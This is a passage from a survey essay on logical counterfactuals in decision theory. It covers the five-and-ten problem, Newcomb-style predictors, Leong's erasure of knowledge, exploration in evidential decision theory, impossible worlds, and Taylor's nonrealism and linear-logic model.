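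Whether the operator gives causal answers depends on how someone writes the universe. In the twin dilemma, the universe is a function that takes an agent as its input. We could write this function in two ways:

- Both players run the agent that the function receives. The operator then fixes both moves, and the agent cooperates.
- One player runs the agent that the function receives, and the other runs the original program, written out in full. The operator then fixes only one move, and the agent defects.

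The driver can't tell his two exits apart, so they would presumably have the same label, and the operator would fix his choice at both. The charge that the operator is simply CDT is therefore too strong. But the example supports the more general objection, because whoever wrote the universe function had already decided which moves depend on the agent.

The operator's author more or less agreed, and answered that these counterfactuals would probably work with any decision theory. The author had never aimed to solve hard decisions. Agents that reasoned with proofs about themselves were failing even the five-and-ten problem, perhaps the easiest decision the author could imagine. The author had in mind an extension that could also express updateless decision theory.

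This is a good defense of a modest claim. With the two bills, everyone agrees on what depends on the choice, so it isn't circular to assume this, and the operator removes the spurious proof. A general theory of counterfactuals would still need a rule for writing the universe function.

The author's concession about agents that read each other's code goes further, because in that case the problem remains even if we have found every place where the agent matters. We can write the universe so that the opponent in that example, which cooperates only if this makes the other player cooperate, reads whichever agent is actually playing. The copy is then in the right place, but the opponent won't cooperate with it because its choice is fixed, whereas the opponent might have cooperated with the original agent.

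The proposed remedy is that other agents treat a commitment and a live decision alike. This amounts to assuming that the opponent's response depends only on which move the agent makes, and that assumption is false for this opponent.

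## Accounts that do not build a consistent alternative theory

An opaque copy lets an agent suppose a different action without contradiction, but someone has to decide what the copy replaces. Some researchers think we can make sense of an agent's alternatives without constructing a second theory. If they are right, that decision may be unnecessary.

### What the agent has not worked out

On the simplest of these accounts, an agent may suppose any mathematical statement that it doesn't explicitly know to be false. An agent explicitly knows a number if it has the number itself, or a description that yields it with almost no computation, so knowing the code of a slow program doesn't count as knowing its output. A deliberating agent has the source code of A() but doesn't yet know its output, so it may suppose different outputs.

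An agent that has never factored 3,871 can suppose that the number is prime and infer that 7 doesn't divide it. If the agent later finds that 3,871 is 7 × 553, it withdraws the supposition and everything it inferred only from that. Until then, it reasons much as mathematicians do about open conjectures.

This approach works only while the agent doesn't know which action it will take. Löb's theorem can give an agent a short proof of its own action before it acts, and the approach then no longer lets it suppose the other action. After acting, the agent can't ask how much it would have got by taking the ten, so it can't judge whether it chose well. An onlooker with a faster computer can work out the agent's action sooner, so it has to stop asking about the alternative even earlier.

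The ignorance criterion also permits too much. An agent that hasn't yet studied U() doesn't know whether taking the ten would pay 10 or nothing, and both are consistent with what it knows. The criterion determines what the agent may suppose, but not what follows from that supposition.

What would follow from an agent's action sometimes depends on what the agent knows. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes two people who each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if they hear either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. Someone who hears that the other will choose A should hold that choice fixed, while someone who hears that the choices will match should let the other's choice vary with their own. If the two people hear different facts, only one of them will treat the choices as linked, even though both are considering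 the same pair of choices.

In the twin dilemma, we had to add an axiom that either fixed the other player's move or tied it to the agent's. Here, the agent's information provides that axiom. But an agent who learns both facts has only one consistent choice left, and needs another way to consider B.

### Erasing knowledge

Leong proposes erasing some of what the agent knows until more than one action is consistent with what remains. The resulting alternatives are "raw counterfactuals", complete and consistent descriptions of how things could have been.

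For example, suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would take that box alone. An agent that sees the money can infer that it will leave the $1,000 behind. Leong erases the agent's decision and also the fact that the large box is full. Two kinds of agent remain:

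- those that take one box, see the million and get it;
- those that take both, see an empty large box and get $1,000.

Leong therefore recommends taking one box. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek finds it more intuitive to take both, since the agent can see the money. Erasure doesn't resolve this disagreement. If the predictor were only nearly perfect, we could erase the decision but keep the observation that the box is full. Both choices would then be consistent with the remaining information, and taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more.

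The method easily handles the choice between the two bills. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. The agent can work this out without remembering that it maximizes its payoff, knowledge that would rule out taking the five.

Erasing that knowledge causes a problem when the agent has later choices. Suppose that taking one transparent box leads to a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten how it decides can't predict what it would choose later, so neither first choice has a definite payoff. Leong solves this by comparing whole policies, each of which specifies the first choice and the response to every later offer.

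A critic in the comments objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem. Leong replied that the proposal was at an early stage. He conceded that even with a good rule for what to erase, we would still have to justify caring about raw counterfactuals, but he expected this to be much easier than justifying caring about inconsistent situations. He may be right, but the rule would have to do what the list of places for the opaque copy did. Erasing the sight of the money along with the decision amounts to letting the contents of the box vary with the action.

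They also disagreed about who should do the erasing. Leong regards a problem with only one consistent action as trivial until a theorist modifies it. The critic thought that the agent itself has to reason about actions it knows it won't take, and gave the example of a predictor that cooks only meals it predicts the agent will eat. If the predictor serves a meal the agent dislikes, the agent can infer that it will eat the meal. It should still refuse such meals, because the predictor then never serves them. How an agent would respond to an impossible situation can therefore affect which situations it gets into. Leong handles this by having the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents the situation, even if the situation could never occur.

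### Conditioning and exploration

In evidential decision theory, the agent keeps everything it knows and evaluates each action by the payoff it should expect on learning that it takes that action. This expectation is undefined for an action to which the agent assigns probability zero. The obvious fix is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do.

Soares and Fallenstein show why this may not be enough. Their example resembles the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but here the unusual action is the best one. If the agent learned that it was taking that action, it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. When it compares its options, it may count this expense against the best action and prefer a worse one. The conditional expectation is now defined, but it includes the effects of whatever would have caused the action.

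The same fault can cost an agent money even when both of its actions have a reasonable probability. In another of their examples, an agent owns shares in a company and sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million, and explains the procedure, in exactly two cases:

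- there is no scandal and the agent will pay;
- there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

Once the agent has received the request, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so the agent expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It therefore pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. An agent that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

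Some designers make the agent explore, which means taking each action at random on rare occasions. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that this fails when a predictor can't tell when the agent is exploring. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might know only the agent's usual choice. If the agent usually takes only the second box, the predictor fills it, and the agent gets $1,001,000 when it explores by taking both, so it learns to take both. The predictor then leaves the second box empty. The agent now gets nothing when it explores by taking only that box, so it keeps taking both and gets $1,000.

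If the agent decides whether to explore at an early stage of its reasoning, the predictor can have access to that decision. But the later stages have access to it too, so when the agent isn't exploring, the other actions have probability zero again.

The post turns this dilemma into a test. The agent receives accurate prior probabilities, which allow for exploration, and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. It must then state what it expects from each action, and it usually takes the action with the highest stated expectation. An agent that ignores the observation can calculate the expectations from the prior, but wastes information. One that uses the observation may have to divide by zero. Comparing the agent's predictions with what happens checks only the prediction for the action it takes.

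One commenter called exploration a hack and thought an agent should be able to rely on the natural uncertainty it has before it finishes thinking. Another pointed out that learning algorithms need exploration when they choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs. The first replied that exploration gives those algorithms information for later rounds, but in a single decision it only makes the counterfactuals well defined. The post's author agreed that it was a hack but was content to use it for now.

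Demski favors a different repair, treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. An agent can then have expectations about an action of probability zero, and Demski claims this can protect it from both spurious proofs and Troll Bridge. But the ordinary probabilities no longer determine those expectations, so they need another source. Ordinary conditioning doesn't require anyone to choose what varies with the action, because everything correlated with the action varies, including the scandal.

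### Impossible worlds

On Stalnaker and Lewis's account of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true because its "if" clause holds in no possible world. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. They would agree that "if 2 divided 17, then 17 would not be prime" is true, but deny that "if 2 divided 17, then 17 would be prime" is also true.

Defenders of the standard account, such as Timothy Williamson, reply that our intuitions mislead us here. When we accept "if P, then Q", we usually reject "if P, then not Q", and we do this out of habit even when P is impossible. Both conclusions about 17 do follow from the supposition and ordinary arithmetic, since arithmetic proves that 17 is prime. Opponents answer that a proof that ignores the supposition doesn't show what would follow from it.

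An agent doesn't need to settle this dispute. If the standard account is correct, "if A() had returned 10, the payoff would have been 0" is true but useless, and the agent needs some other relation between actions and payoffs.

Opponents of the standard account often add impossible worlds to the possible ones. We can think of an impossible world as a collection of sentences that may be inconsistent and need not include all its consequences. One such world contains A() = 10, U() = 10 and much of ordinary arithmetic, but not every sentence. This gives agents the worlds that models of PA couldn't provide. But another impossible world contains A() = 10 and U() = 0, so we need a measure of similarity to choose between them, and that measure has to determine which facts change with the action.

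Kocurek reviews other accounts, some of which use causal models with nodes for facts that couldn't have been otherwise, much as Soares and Fallenstein add a node for an algorithm. He argues that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than its supporters suppose.

The phrase "the agent's algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets". "If the number of planets were nine" can mean that there is one more planet or, if the phrase refers to the number eight itself, that eight is nine. Similarly, "if the agent's algorithm had returned 10" may mean that the agent had a different algorithm, which is possible, or that the function it actually uses had a different output, which is impossible.

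Kocurek thinks supposing a different algorithm is arguably enough for FDT's usual recommendations, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion. This supposition also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they follow. The impossible supposition matters only for an agent that is certain it would still have the same function if its algorithm had returned something else. Kocurek suggests this certainty may be reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code.

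An agent that knows its code is A needs a further assumption to conclude that it would still have had that code if it had acted differently. If it instead thinks that its code would have been different, it has to determine whether the predictor would have modeled that different code. Yudkowsky and Soares met this obstacle in their variant of FDT.

For cases that need the impossible supposition, Kocurek answers one of Schwarz's objections. If an agent supposes "P and not-P", both P and not-P seem to have probability 1, although their probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. An agent may use "not" nonclassically and so be certain of a sentence that the agent writes as "P and not-P". The theorist's "not" keeps its classical meaning, and the probabilities that the theorist assigns to P and not-P still add up to 1.

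On this approach, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words that express it. To evaluate a counterpossible, we look for combinations of a world and a reasonable interpretation that make the "if" clause true, and check whether the "then" clause is also true. The symbol c allowed something similar, since changing its interpretation changed the action without changing arithmetic. But we could either reinterpret "A()" only where it describes the agent's action, or also reinterpret it where it describes the prediction. Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and that the problem remains in this sense.

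### Rejecting logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor, who has written several posts about the five-and-ten problem, thinks we should abandon logical counterfactuals. Her argument begins with a robot:

1. The robot learns that its source code is A. It then takes action X, although it believes that it could take Y.
2. Later, it runs A on the same observations and confirms that A returns X.
3. If it could have taken Y, then it takes Y in some possible world.
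4. In that world, A returns Y. But a calculation shows that A returns X, so the world is contradictory.

Taylor offers two ways out. One is counterfactual nonrealism, which rejects step 3 on the grounds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot is merely uncertain about what it will do, and it can use this uncertainty to compare conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get at least 5". Once it knows its action, all conditionals about Y become trivially true.

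Unlike most accounts, nonrealism doesn't require anyone to list what varies with the action. The agent uses whatever it can prove, so a proof about the payoff takes account of every twin and predictor. But nonrealism still has the problem of spurious proofs, and the agent probably needs something like the chicken rule, which makes it vulnerable to Troll Bridge. Taylor mainly worried that agents with different knowledge will accept different conditionals, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice.

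Her other proposal is to reject step 4. A policy specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations, and one program can't produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y after seeing that its code was A, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, so it would not have seen that its code was A. The robot wrongly assumed that its later actions couldn't affect what it had already seen.

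With policy-dependent source code, a proof that A returns X doesn't contradict the supposition that the agent returns Y, because supposing Y means supposing that the agent's code isn't A. But we still have to choose which code it has instead. One commenter suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version, but noted that a universe like Troll Bridge could give a worse outcome to programs with such exceptions. The suggestion also doesn't settle whether a twin would have the modified code.

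If the code were different, the programmers would have written something else, and something before that would have been different too. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes two intuitions that make this a problem in a deterministic universe. If you had chosen differently, you wouldn't have violated any law of nature, and the universe wouldn't have had a different beginning. It is hard to keep both, although Gallow argues that we can. Taylor is willing to let the beginning change. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, she objects that causal decision theory supposes physically impossible events. A demon that would destroy the universe if anything violated physics should make no difference to any choice, but it would disrupt these suppositions.

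Demski thought that imagining a different past could lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times, and going left has always yielded 10. To consider going right, it must imagine a universe in which it was given code that goes right despite this experience. That universe may be so different that going right probably yields 100 there. The agent would then go right for a payoff that isn't available in the actual world. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine that a program designed to maximize its payoff still does so when it goes right. But she conceded that the case resembles the Smoking Lesion, and that she hadn't fully worked out the theory.

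### A logic of resources

Taylor later built a model of nonrealism in linear logic, where using a premise consumes it. A vending machine that turns $1 into a candy bar is a simple example, because the dollar is gone afterward. The two bills give the agent two rules:

```
TakeFive: Start → End and $5
TakeTen:  Start → End and $10
```

The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to End with as much money as possible. One proof uses TakeFive and another uses TakeTen, but the agent can carry out only one because either rule uses up Start. Both choices therefore exist as possible proofs, although there is no fact about what the unused rule would have produced.

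To include the source code, Taylor adds a token that the agent receives after acting, and a rule that turns the token into the fact that its program M returned that action. The agent can't use this rule to predict its choice, because it doesn't have the token yet. If it learned in advance that M returns "five", it could take the ten, derive a contradiction and so "prove" that it gets $1,000,000. An agent that seeks the highest guaranteed payoff would then take the ten, so the advance information would be wrong. Modal UDT gets the same protection by trying the best outcome first.

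The model also depends on M having no fixed time limit. If M had to answer within a known number of steps, the agent could run it for that long and learn its action first.

Leong argued that almost any formalism would avoid the five-and-ten problem if it didn't use the material conditional for counterfactuals, so success there is weak evidence for linear logic. Taylor replied that the model was instead meant to show that an agent can have real choices within a formalism while believing that its choices match the output of a particular machine. The model does show this, but someone has to write the rules that specify what each action produces, and in Newcomb's problem those rules would have to specify how the prediction depends on the action.

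Building the model made Taylor more sympathetic to nonrealism. She became less concerned about agents judging one another and more concerned that policy-dependent source code needs a collection of deterministic universes, while nonrealism needs only one.

### Are counterfactuals circular?

In *$1000 USD prize*, Leong offered $1000 for the best post about his claim that we can understand counterfactuals only "from within the counterfactual perspective". He argues that we reject some counterfactuals as crazy, such as the claim that the world would explode if he published a post, because an agent that relied on them would make bad decisions. But to judge this, we have to consider how agents with different ideas about counterfactuals would perform in various possible worlds, so we must already have an idea of which worlds are possible and what would happen in them.

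Leong doesn't consider this fatal, because any justification must eventually stop or return to something it has already used, and going in a circle may be better than stopping with no justification.

The winning entry was *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, by the user tailcalled. It argues that causation is a real feature of the universe, while counterfactuals are a tool we invented for asking about it. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and those that reason causally leave more descendants. We can describe this without saying what any organism would have done otherwise. But tailcalled concedes that some circularity may return when we say that the organisms spread because of their reasoning.

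The entry also sketches a proof that causal reasoning is best. It assumes unlimited computing power, a designer who cares only about consequences, and programs that affect the world only through their output. Under these assumptions, if two programs behave alike except that one follows causal decision theory more often, that one does better on average. The assumption about output excludes predictors that read the code, but the disagreement is over cases with such predictors. A commenter added that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory.

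Other readers thought causal models had already solved the problem, since we can calculate a counterfactual by changing one variable and recomputing the rest. Leong accepts this for ordinary cases but not for Newcomb's problem. He also considers the objection that we might need counterfactuals to justify using them, but not to explain what they are. He replies that we could follow the rules of a causal model mechanically, but couldn't understand them without thoughts like "if the input were this, the output would be that". This circularity seems less damaging than the one in the opaque copy, because a calculation can give a definite answer even if we need counterfactuals to understand it, but we can't begin the calculation until we know which parts of the universe to change.

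Leong also says that an agent with a particular idea of what is possible will judge agents who share it to be the best decision-makers, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a counterexample. A causal decision theorist will soon play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, it can see that changing its own program would change both players, so it would rather become an agent that cooperates and get 2 than stay as it is and get 1. If it can change its program only after the copying, it treats the other player's program as fixed and declines to change. An agent can therefore reject its own way of evaluating alternatives, but what it adopts instead depends on what it thought its choice could affect at the time.
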